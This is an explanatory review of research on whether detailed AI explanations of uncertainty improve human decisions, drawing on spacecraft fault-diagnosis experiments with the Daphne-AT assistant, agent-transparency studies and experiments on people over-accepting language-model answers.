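# Do detailed AI explanations help people decide well when the AI is uncertain?

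## What AI uncertainty, explanation depth and decision quality mean

AI decision support is software that examines a case and recommends an answer to a person, who then makes the decision. Doctors use it to read scans, and lenders use it to assess applicants. Because the recommendations are sometimes wrong, designers often add a statement of how certain the system is, or the reasons for its answer. Researchers in explainable AI study how these additions affect people's decisions. One open question is whether a detailed explanation of the AI's uncertainty helps people decide better than a word such as "likely".

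*Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022) describes Daphne-AT, an assistant for space crews who may be unable to contact mission control. It receives live readings from the life-support system and helps the crew detect, diagnose and fix faults. Suppose carbon dioxide is building up in the cabin, and an assistant like this finds two possible causes, a full filter or a failing fan, which it ranks as almost equally likely.

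A shallow explanation might read only "Full filter: likely. Failing fan: likely." A deep one would give probabilities of 52% for the filter and 48% for the fan, with reasons. Carbon dioxide has risen slowly for six hours, which fits a filter filling up, but the fan is drawing less current than usual. Measuring airflow at the outlet would distinguish the two, because a failing fan reduces it and a full filter of this type does not.

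Neither explanation identifies which part the astronaut should replace, but the deep one shows her what to measure next. It also takes her longer to read while the air gets worse, and the analysis may impress her so much that she just replaces the filter because it was listed first.

### Four meanings of "uncertainty"

AI uncertainty is how unsure the AI is about its answer. In the astronaut's case, the AI is split 52% to 48% about the fault she faces. The 52% is a confidence score, the probability the AI reports that its answer is correct. Low confidence and high uncertainty mean the same thing.

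Reliability is the share of an AI's answers that are correct over a set of cases. An assistant that correctly diagnoses 90 faults in 100 may still be evenly split on this one. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, connects reliability to uncertainty about a single case. If the assistant is well calibrated, its first choice is right about 52% of the time across all the faults where it reports 52% confidence. Many systems are poorly calibrated. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that neural networks are systematically miscalibrated and that language models tend to be overconfident.

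An experimenter can therefore make an AI "uncertain" in two ways. She can lower its confidence in some cases and display the score, which warns participants exactly where they need it, or she can lower its reliability and display nothing, which leaves them to discover the errors themselves. In fault diagnosis, *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025) examined the AI's accuracy, and a later experiment by the same group examined its uncertainty.

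The remaining two meanings concern the source of the uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the world. LaRocco and colleagues give the example of a patient for whom several treatments have good evidence and the literature does not clearly favour one. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a gap in what the model has learned, for example when its training data included too few similar patients. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) explains that an AI's uncertainty about a single prediction combines both, so the astronaut cannot tell from "52%" alone whether the readings are ambiguous or the assistant's training data included very few failing fans.

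LaRocco and colleagues asked 136 American clinicians who prescribe drugs what they wanted from an AI under two kinds of uncertainty, described without their technical names. When the case itself was ambiguous, 71.0% wanted the AI to lay out the competing options and 15.3% wanted it to recommend nothing. When the AI lacked experience of such cases, only 36.9% wanted the options and 46.9% preferred no recommendation. These are stated preferences, mostly from one university hospital system, and they don't show whether the clinicians would decide better if they got what they asked for.

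A coin toss is the standard example of randomness, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes from this that reducible and irreducible uncertainty are distinct only relative to a particular model. For example, if a filter fault and a fan fault produce identical readings on the existing sensors, a model limited to those sensors can't determine which fault occurred, but one airflow measurement would settle it.

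Specialists also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, imagine a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one certain that the answer is yes and the other certain that it is no. Its epistemic uncertainty is at the maximum if defined as disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if defined by how many plausible models remain. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite measurements across a wide range of methods in which estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. A designer who wants to show people which kind of uncertainty they face may therefore have only two estimates that give much the same information.

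Young (2026) proved in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that epistemic uncertainty can't be defined by the common textbook claim that more data reduces it but doesn't reduce aleatoric uncertainty. In his construction, all the training data come from one region, and a hidden fact determines the answers in another. More data from the first region never reduces the uncertainty about the second, but a single observation from the second removes it. By analogy, ten thousand more records of healthy fans may teach an assistant nothing about failing ones.

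Uncertainty also comes from outside the model. *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI* (Förster, Hagn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 92 papers and sorted the sources of uncertainty into the data, the model, the method that generates the explanation, and the person reading it. Researchers had mostly studied each source in isolation. The explanation method deserves particular attention because a fluent list of reasons can misrepresent what drove the AI's answer.

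### What makes an explanation deep

Explanation depth is how much information an AI gives to support its advice, from a bare answer to numerical likelihoods with detailed reasons. This scale combines several things that a designer could vary separately.

One kind of detail is numerical precision. People may read "likely" as anything from slightly better than even to nearly certain, and two causes that are both called "likely" could have probabilities of 52% and 48% or 60% and 40%. Another kind is the amount of reasoning, which includes the readings that support or count against each cause and what would tell the causes apart. A probability alone gives none of this. A third kind is length, which is a poor guide to the other two. "52%" takes up about as much space as "likely", and a long paragraph can repeat a single reason without naming the decisive test, which may fit in a short one.

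An explanation's length matters mostly because of the time and effort needed to read it. Mental workload is the mental effort a task demands, which researchers measure by questionnaire, response time or performance on a second task done at the same time. Information overload occurs when additional information makes decisions worse or slower because the reader cannot process it. How soon this happens presumably depends on the text, the reader and the time available.

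Designers can also choose which part of an answer to attach the uncertainty to. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty markings on the individual words or word fragments of a language model's answer, on the relations between its claims, and on the answer as a whole. Marking words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more often, but there was no evidence that it made them better at catching the AI's errors.

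Experiments often change several of these at once. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on spacecraft faults that compared qualitative likelihoods with numerical likelihoods accompanied by detailed justifications. If two such conditions produce different results, a designer learns that the combination works but not which part of it to keep.

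### Decision quality in a two-option task

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses "decision quality" to mean any measure that depends only on which decisions are right or wrong, which excludes speed. The most common such measure is accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct.

Reliance is the behavior of accepting or rejecting the AI's advice, while trust is an attitude toward the AI. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) warn against using one as a substitute for the other, since a person may distrust a system and still have to depend on it. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Overreliance is accepting incorrect advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice.

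For a task with two options, a short formula connects these behaviours to accuracy:

team accuracy = r·a + (1 − r)·b

Here r is the AI's reliability, a is the rate at which the person accepts correct advice, and b is the rate at which she rejects wrong advice. The first term covers cases where the AI is right and she accepts its advice. The second covers cases where the AI is wrong and she rejects its advice, which in a two-option task always means choosing the right answer. Overreliance is 1 − b and underreliance is 1 − a.

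Suppose an AI is right 60% of the time, and a person accepts 70% of its correct advice and rejects 50% of its wrong advice. Her accuracy is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62. If an explanation makes her 15 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, correct or wrong, she accepts 85% of the correct advice and rejects 35% of the wrong advice. Her accuracy rises to 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.65.

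Her accuracy has risen by three points, but she is no better at telling right advice from wrong. She accepted correct advice 20 points more often than wrong advice both before the change (70% against 50%) and after it (85% against 65%). The extra accuracy comes entirely from agreeing more often with an AI that is right more often than not. In general, if acceptance of correct and wrong advice rises by the same amount d, accuracy changes by (2r − 1)·d, where r is the share of the AI's advice that is correct. Schoeffer and colleagues proved that when people cannot tell right advice from wrong at all, their expected accuracy rises linearly with how often they accept advice, as long as the AI beats chance.

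When two options are nearly tied, persuasion alone can improve accuracy only slightly. If a calibrated assistant gives a 52% probability that the filter is at fault, then r for cases like it is 0.52, and persuading people to accept the advice 15 percentage points more often raises accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. A large gain in such cases suggests that people are telling good advice from bad, or that the AI is right more often than its low confidence implies. This inference is weaker when there are more than two options, as in most real fault diagnosis, because someone who rejects a wrong answer can choose another wrong one, so accepting the AI's advice more often can raise accuracy by more.

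Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the worked example in a laboratory study, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI that was right on exactly 75% of the listings. Some participants saw only the AI's overall recommendation. Others also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation for each assessment and for the overall recommendation.

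The second group, which saw the richer display, accepted correct advice more often than the first (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). Its accuracy was higher, at 66.9% against 61.8%, but Mishra and colleagues found that the groups differed almost exactly as they would if people had simply agreed with the AI more. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that the richer display helped people tell correct advice from wrong. Both groups would have reached 75% by accepting all the advice, so neither achieved what Schoeffer and colleagues call complementarity, where the person's involvement makes the final decisions better than the AI's own.

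The rates a and b can suggest reliance where there is none, because somebody who ignores the AI still "accepts" its advice whenever she reaches the same answer. If she is right by herself on 70% of the cases the AI gets right and on half of those it gets wrong, she produces a = 0.7 and b = 0.5 without relying on the AI. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance only over cases where the person's own recommendation and the AI's differ. To find those cases, researchers can ask for a first answer before they show the advice, as most of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did. However, people may then stick to their first answer, and many real decisions have no such first step.

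### Interactions, ceilings and experimental designs

The claim that detailed explanations help most when the AI is uncertain describes an interaction effect, in which the effect of one factor (explanation depth) depends on the level of another (AI uncertainty). The accuracies in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty | Cost of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
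| Basic explanations | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Advanced explanations | 83% | 65% | 18 points |
| Gain from depth | 3 points | 15 points | |

Depth adds 3 points when uncertainty is low and 15 when it is high, and the interaction is the difference between those gains, 12 points. The last column shows the same 12 points as a reduction in the loss from uncertainty. Advanced explanations make up only part of that loss here, since people who get them still do 18 points worse on the uncertain cases. If depth had added 3 points in both columns, there would be no interaction, but depth would still help.

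To establish an interaction, a researcher has to test whether the 12 points themselves differ from zero. A gain can be statistically significant under high uncertainty and not under low even when the two gains hardly differ. In the used-car experiment, showing the separate assessments added 1.4 points to accuracy without explanations and 3.0 points with them. Mishra and colleagues tested the difference between these gains and could not distinguish it from zero. With separate groups of equal size, the difference between two gains has twice the standard error of their average, so estimating the difference as precisely as the average takes about four times as many participants.

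A ceiling effect can create a spurious interaction between explanation depth and uncertainty. If people with basic explanations already get 97% of the easy cases right, better explanations can add at most 3 points there, while the hard cases leave much more room for improvement. Mishra and colleagues excluded professional car dealers and appraisers from their sample because they feared such a ceiling. The problem also occurs well below 100%. An explanation that doubles the odds of a correct decision raises accuracy from 50% to about 67%, but from 90% only to about 95%. Depth then seems to help far more in the hard cases when measured in percentage points, even though it helps equally in both when measured in odds. The interaction in the invented table remains when measured in odds, since depth multiplies them by about 1.2 under low uncertainty and about 1.9 under high uncertainty.

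In a between-subjects design, each participant sees one condition, so nothing carries over, but differences in skill between the groups add noise. In a within-subjects design, each participant goes through all the conditions and is compared with herself. This design can detect effects with fewer participants, but what someone learns in one session may help her in the next. An astronaut who has read a detailed account of why fans fail still remembers it when the explanations become basic again, which shrinks the measured benefit of detail. Researchers usually vary the order of the sessions, which spreads the carry-over evenly across conditions but doesn't remove it. The spacecraft experiment by Dutta and colleagues gave every participant both kinds of explanation and both levels of uncertainty. Mishra and colleagues combined the two designs. Each participant saw only one type of display, but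 saw both listings on which the AI's two assessments agreed and listings on which they conflicted.

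## The case that detailed explanations help most when the AI is uncertain

The main argument that numbers and reasons help most when the AI is uncertain is that people then have to choose between the options themselves. Suppose an astronaut's assistant is 95% sure that a filter is full. She loses little by reading only "Full filter: likely", because she will nearly always be right to replace the filter. But if the assistant is split 52% to 48% between the filter and the fan, she needs to know how close the two probabilities are and what evidence would settle the choice, and she can't learn either from the word "likely".

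Some invented repair times show how much can depend on it. Suppose exactly one part is faulty, either part takes 20 minutes to replace, and the astronaut finds out at once whether a replacement has worked. She starts with the likelier part and moves on to the other if that fails. If p is the probability of the likelier cause, the repair takes 20 + (1 − p)·20 minutes on average. A two-minute airflow measurement that settles the question brings this to 22 minutes whatever p is, so the measurement saves

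(1 − p)·20 − 2 minutes.

Taking the measurement saves 7.6 minutes at 52% but wastes one minute at 95%, because she would almost certainly have started with the right part anyway. An explanation that mentions the measurement is therefore valuable in the near tie and slightly harmful in the clear case, even before counting the time spent reading it.

The probabilities themselves matter more when the repairs take different amounts of time. If the filter takes 10 minutes to replace and the fan takes 20, starting with the filter is quicker on average unless the fan is more than twice as likely to be at fault. The labels "Failing fan: likely. Full filter: possible" could describe a 60–40 split, where she should start with the filter (22 minutes on average against 24), or an 80–20 split, where she should start with the fan (22 minutes against 26). Here the number is most useful near the point where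 the best choice changes, which needn't be a 50–50 split. It is least useful when one cause is much more likely than the other, because she would then make the same choice under any plausible reading of "likely".

Neither calculation requires the astronaut to trust the assistant more. Persuasion alone adds almost nothing to accuracy when the options are nearly tied, so a large benefit in those cases would have to come from something else, such as a further check or knowledge that she has and the assistant lacks.

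Engineers who design assistants for space crews expect such ties. In *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022) describe readings that fit both a clogged filter and a malfunctioning sensor. The first version of their assistant, Daphne-AT, could not use the crew's observations. The version in development would ask a crew member to look at the filter, then update the diagnosis using both her answer and the sensor readings. In *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage*, Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher (2026) likewise warn that a first alert may not identify the cause, and that the deciding evidence may be something the crew has noticed or may be in a place they can't safely reach. In one of their scenarios, which starts from a real false alarm about ammonia on the International Space Station, suspected contamination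 restricts where the crew can go, and a mobile robot collects the evidence.

A weakness of this argument is that a long explanation may only restate the readings that produced the 52%. If the assistant has already weighed those readings correctly, an astronaut gains nothing by weighing them again. A detailed explanation can help her decide only if it leads her to new evidence, reminds her of something the assistant left out, or exposes a mistake in its reasoning.

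### The SAT model and its early tests

Military researchers made a broader case for disclosing an AI's uncertainty more than a decade before the Daphne experiment. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, proposed the SAT model, which specifies what an interface should show someone supervising an autonomous agent such as a robot. The model builds on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person first perceives the elements of a situation, then understands what they mean together, and finally projects what will happen next.

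The SAT model sorts information about the agent into three matching levels. Level 1 covers its current state, goals and proposed action. Level 2 adds its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 adds what it expects to happen, including the likelihood of success and any uncertainty about that projection. For the astronaut, level 1 would be "replace the filter", level 2 would be the slow rise in carbon dioxide and the other readings, and level 3 would be the chance that the air recovers after the replacement.

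Daphne's explanations fit this scheme only loosely, because they give likelihoods for what has already broken rather than for what will happen next. Still, the Basic explanations in the 2026 experiment resemble a rough version of level 3 without level 2, and the Advanced ones add the reasons and give more precise likelihoods.

Chen and colleagues suggested that in an urgent situation, the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough, without the reasons (level 2). That seems right when the projection strongly favors one outcome. But "Replace the filter, 52% chance of success" gives the astronaut no way to improve on nearly even odds. By the argument above, this is when she needs the reasons, though she may also have the least time to read them.

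Chen and colleagues did not expect trust to rise with transparency, since someone who learns that a system is unreliable ought to trust it less. They expected more information to increase workload, because the operator has more to read and process, but thought designers could offset part of this by having the agent calculate the chances of success instead of the operator.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the approach on people commanding a mixed group of simulated unmanned vehicles. For every mission, an AI agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different level of transparency in each block. The agent was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or intelligence reports.

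Performance, trust and perceived usability rose with each increase in transparency. Workload did not increase on either subjective or objective measures, nor did response time. Mercado and colleagues contrasted this with earlier research, in which people performed better with more transparency but worked harder and took longer. The results count against the assumption that more disclosure always slows people down, though failing to detect an increase doesn't prove that the extra information required no extra work or time.

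This result is useful to the case for detailed explanations because of the source of the agent's errors. If a plan is wrong because the agent didn't account for the commander's intent, someone who knows that intent may spot the omission in the agent's reasons. A bare recommendation gives her less to compare with what she knows. But the experiment only compared levels of disclosure. It didn't compare cases where the agent was sure with cases where it was unsure, so it can't show that disclosure helps more when the agent is unsure.

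Later evidence on uncertainty information is mixed. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, Bhaskara (2017) reviewed five studies for Australia's defence science agency and found that information about an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but that adding uncertainty had much less consistent effects. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, trust rose only once the display included uncertainty. In an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, showing the agent's reasoning raised trust but adding uncertainty did not. Their participants' situation awareness improved when they saw reasons and predicted outcomes, but not when they also saw uncertainty. Uncertainty information lowered usability ratings in a 2016 study by Stowers and colleagues but raised them in Mercado and colleagues' experiment.

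*Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which reports two experiments on interfaces built around the SAT model, also found that trust stopped rising when the interface added information about uncertainty. Chen and colleagues wanted trust to match reliability, so this isn't necessarily a failure. Trust and usability ratings are also poor substitutes for measuring whether people make better decisions when the AI is uncertain. A later systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, concludes that showing the information behind an agent's proposals should improve performance without adding workload if the display is well designed, though results vary between tasks and types of agent.

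### The earlier Daphne experiments

Selva and colleagues came to the question gradually. Their prototype, Daphne-AT, takes most of its answers from a knowledge graph, a network of several hundred linked entries covering life-support components, the faults they can develop and the procedures for fixing them. In 2021 they described the prototype's explanations as still relatively unsophisticated and planned to improve them.

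In *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, Josan, Dutta and colleagues (2022) first tested whether the assistant was useful at all. Twelve people with scientific or technical backgrounds, aged about 25 on average, dealt with urgent life-support faults in a virtual 3D model of HERA, the ground habitat where NASA rehearses long missions. Each participant had one session with Daphne-AT and one without it, with five faults in each session.

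With the assistant, participants correctly identified, diagnosed and resolved an average of 4.1 faults out of five, against 2.7 without it. Their workload score on a standard NASA questionnaire fell from 66.0 to 45.5. Situation awareness was slightly higher with the assistant, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). At HERA, where the participants were professionals, Texas A&M Engineering reports that Daphne-AT did not significantly change how long they took to resolve faults.

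The laboratory test compared having an assistant with having none, so it can't show what explanations contribute. Its workload result is still relevant to the worry about overload. Participants found the work easier even though they had an extra source of information to read, presumably because the assistant did some of the searching and diagnosing for them. Whether a longer explanation also saves work depends on what the reader would have to do without it.

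*Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022) then tested the effect of the explanations alone. Participants received a diagnosis and a recommendation in both sessions, but an explanation of the diagnosis in only one. The study measured performance, trust, situation awareness and workload.

The 2025 experiment by Dutta and colleagues used the same comparison but also varied the assistant's accuracy. They randomly assigned 30 people to an assistant with high, medium or low accuracy, and each person completed one session with explanations and one without. With explanations, participants performed better, measured by how many faults they diagnosed correctly and how long they took. In surveys, they also reported more trust in the assistant, better situation awareness and more confidence in their answers. Dutta and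 colleagues did not report a benefit for workload.

The assistant's accuracy significantly affected people's performance, workload and confidence, but not their trust, whereas explanations did raise trust. With about ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of accuracy on trust. Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt that explanations bring trust into line with reliability.

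The experiment also doesn't settle the question about uncertainty, because an assistant with low accuracy may give all its diagnoses with equal confidence. The argument for detailed explanations applies when the assistant can detect that the leading answers are almost equally likely and can explain why.

### The 2026 experiment on uncertainty

The most direct evidence for that argument comes from the 2026 randomised controlled experiment by Dutta and colleagues, in which participants diagnosed simulated spacecraft faults with Daphne's help. Everyone completed one session with Basic explanations, which gave qualitative likelihoods, and one with Advanced explanations, which gave numerical likelihoods and detailed justifications. Both sessions had a balanced mix of scenarios with and without highly uncertain diagnoses.

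Dutta and colleagues found that task performance, trust in Daphne, reliance on its recommendations, satisfaction and self-reported confidence all declined significantly under high uncertainty. Advanced explanations were particularly effective at improving performance when uncertainty was high, and the researchers concluded that explanation depth plays a key role in reducing the harm from uncertainty.

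Only the decline in task performance is clearly a loss, and Dutta and colleagues report that Advanced explanations have a special benefit there. Someone facing a near tie ought to be less confident in her answer than she would be in a clear case, and ought to rely less on the first diagnosis in the list. An explanation that restored her confidence and reliance to their usual levels without improving her choices would make matters worse.

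Some of that loss may also be impossible to recover. If a calibrated assistant has used all the available evidence and gives its first choice a 52% chance, nobody with only the same evidence can expect to be right more than 52% of the time. Explanations can raise accuracy above that only if participants have information Daphne lacks or can make a further check.

The study's abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size. It doesn't state the number of participants, their accuracy in each of the four combinations of explanation and uncertainty, the order of the sessions or any time limits. It also doesn't state whether the researchers tested the interaction between explanation and uncertainty, so "particularly effective" may mean only that the gain was statistically significant under high uncertainty and not under low.

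A small experiment can estimate the interaction only roughly. In the invented table of accuracies from the previous section, depth adds 3 points under low uncertainty and 15 under high. Suppose 30 people each diagnose five faults in each of the four combinations of depth and uncertainty. Even if everyone benefits equally from depth, the estimated interaction of 12 points has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way, while the average benefit of 9 points has a margin of about 7. This experiment would probably detect that advanced explanations help, but it would often fail to detect that they help more under uncertainty. Researchers would need about 85 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the interaction. If the 2026 experiment was no larger than the ones before it, its estimate of the interaction is probably rough.

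### Other explanations for the result

Suppose that the interaction is real. It still might not mean that people understood the near ties better because of the detailed reasons.

The Advanced explanations combined numbers with justifications, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. If the numbers produced the whole benefit, a designer could show only "52%" and "48%", and the astronaut wouldn't have to read several paragraphs while the air gets worse. The numbers might be unnecessary if the benefit came from the reasons. It may also take both, with people using the numbers to notice a tie and the reasons to help resolve it. Other researchers have separated numbers from reasons.

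Numbers could also have improved performance in a way that wouldn't carry over to a real spacecraft. Suppose that in ten uncertain scenarios the Basic display uses the same word for the two leading causes and doesn't make clear which is more likely. A participant who picks between them at random gets five right on average. With the Advanced display, she can always pick the cause with the higher number. If the experimenters happened to make that cause the true one in eight of the ten scenarios, she gets eight right without reading any of the reasons. With a calibrated assistant and a 52–48 split, the same habit would raise her average only from 5 to 5.2. Ruling this out requires knowing how often Daphne's leading diagnosis was correct in the uncertain scenarios and whether participants with Basic explanations could already tell which diagnosis was leading.

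There may also have been a ceiling effect in the low-uncertainty scenarios. In the first laboratory test, people with the early version of Daphne-AT resolved 82% of all the faults they faced, and they presumably did better still on the easier ones. Designers would still have a good reason to reserve long explanations for uncertain cases, but a ceiling effect would undermine the psychological claim that people make better use of detail when the AI is unsure.

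If the Advanced session always came second, practice alone could make Advanced explanations look especially helpful under high uncertainty. People usually get better at diagnosing faults between a first session and a second, and they have the most room to improve on hard cases. Dutta and colleagues randomised the experiment, so they may well have varied the order of the sessions to control for practice.

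Workload is not among the listed measures, though the same group had measured it in earlier experiments. Better performance on the uncertain scenarios might therefore have required more effort, which a participant can sustain during an experiment but a crew in a long emergency perhaps cannot. Mercado and colleagues found no such increase in effort, but their participants were choosing between plans for vehicles and used different displays.

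The experiment also used a single simulated task, and fault diagnosis suits detailed explanations unusually well. A spacecraft fault has a definite physical cause, and engineers can list most of the candidates in advance and often use a measurement to tell two of them apart. Many uncertain decisions have none of these features. The people who judged used-car prices in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, for example, could not inspect the car.

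## The case that detailed explanations persuade without revealing errors

People who can't check advice themselves often judge it by how well it is argued. A long, specific explanation may therefore make an AI seem competent, so people accept more of its advice, right or wrong. The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues fits this pattern, since the richer display led people to accept more of both the correct and the wrong advice.

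The harm should be greatest when the AI is uncertain, because more of its advice is wrong. Suppose a longer explanation makes people 15 percentage points more likely to accept any advice from a calibrated AI. Over 100 cases where the AI is 95% confident, they accept about 14 more correct answers and less than one more wrong answer. Over 100 cases where it is 52% confident, they accept 7.8 more correct answers and 7.2 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does twice as much damage as rejecting a correct one, the longer explanation does more harm than good in the uncertain cases.

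A persuaded reader may also stop looking for evidence. If a convincing paragraph about the filter makes the astronaut start the repair at once, without measuring the airflow, she loses the time that the measurement would have saved.

### Early experiments and meta-analyses

Many early studies seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. But in the studies that Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the AI alone was more accurate than the people it advised, whether or not they had its help. Explanations could have improved results just by making people agree with the AI more often. Bansal, Wu and colleagues therefore ran experiments on examples where the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate.

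In one study, 1,626 people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence score. Other groups also saw reasons, either highlighted phrases in the reviews or short written arguments for the logic questions.

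Adding reasons did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence score alone and 88% when they also saw reasons for the AI's answer. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, those reasons made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. This did not happen on the book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help, so they may have learned to rely on it less.

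They also tried adapting the explanation to the AI's uncertainty. Participants saw reasons only for the AI's answer when its confidence was high, and reasons for the alternative too when its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in the low-confidence cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. One difficulty is that the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews in each set, so extra scepticism helps only if people direct it mainly at the wrong answers. If they become 10 points less likely to accept the AI's advice on these reviews, whether it is right or wrong, the team-accuracy formula implies that their accuracy on them falls by 4.4 points.

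Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. The researchers found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected performance, and they proposed that the field pay less attention to both. However, an average near zero can hide benefits in some tasks and harms in others, and they had too few studies to test for interactions between explanations and other factors.

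Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a different result for explanations in their more recent analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026). They used AI agents to find 420 papers on generative AI and combine the results. People gained more from working with an AI instead of alone when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002).

This doesn't refute the persuasion view, because people who agree more often with a better-informed adviser also do better than they would alone. The gains were larger where the AI outperformed people, and people and AI together still did worse than the better of the two, by 0.35 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the comparison as exploratory. Experiments with explanations may differ from the others in their tasks or participants, so the explanations may not have caused the larger gains in those experiments.

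### Accepting right and wrong answers from language models

Language models explain their answers by default, and the explanations are usually fluent even when the answers are wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong 13 times, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of those cases. One participant said that the more ChatGPT explained, the more they could rely on the answer.

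Kim and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment in which 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Each question had two possible answers, such as whether or not more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, so half of Theta's answers were wrong, but participants weren't told this.

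| What Theta provided | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages people's accuracy on the questions Theta got right and those it got wrong. Without sources, explanations raised acceptance of correct answers by 11.0 points and of wrong answers by 4.6 points. People therefore became slightly more accurate overall but less accurate when Theta was wrong.

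The larger rise for correct answers suggests that explanations may have been somewhat more persuasive when the answer was right, but Kim and colleagues did not report a significant difference between the two rises. Even with explanations, people accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones, probably because of how the questions were chosen. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered each question correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

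Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65.3% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if it gave no explanation, but only 27.6% did if it gave one. With an explanation, their average confidence in their own answers rose from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. In a real conversation, a follow-up question might have exposed the error.

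Showing sources without explanations had a more selective effect, raising acceptance of correct answers by 6.2 points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by 10.0. Adding an explanation to the sources brought acceptance of wrong answers almost back to its level for answers with neither. Most participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people were right 37.0% of the time if they had clicked and 24.2% if they hadn't, though people who choose to click may be more careful anyway.

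Some explanations contained evidence that the answer was wrong. In the Brazil question, Theta answered yes but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, so Brazil has about half the continent's people. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and Kim and colleagues didn't assign the contradictions at random, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference. ChatGPT wrote the consistent explanations for the other nine wrong answers when the researchers asked it why the wrong answer was correct.

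Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used harder mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Their participants had finished high school and could follow the arguments, but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Five groups of 25 people judged whether eight AI answers were right. Half of the answers were wrong.

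In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw only the model's answer accepted 60.4% of correct answers and 54.2% of wrong ones. People who also read an explanation supporting the answer accepted 74.0% of correct answers and 58.0% of wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, but their data support this only weakly. Each group judged wrong answers only about 100 times, so the 3.8-point difference has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 points. Another group saw the model's raw reasoning, which is the text it generates before answering, and accepted 75.0% of correct answers and 54.0% of wrong ones. Compared with people who saw only the answer, this group accepted more correct answers but no more wrong ones.

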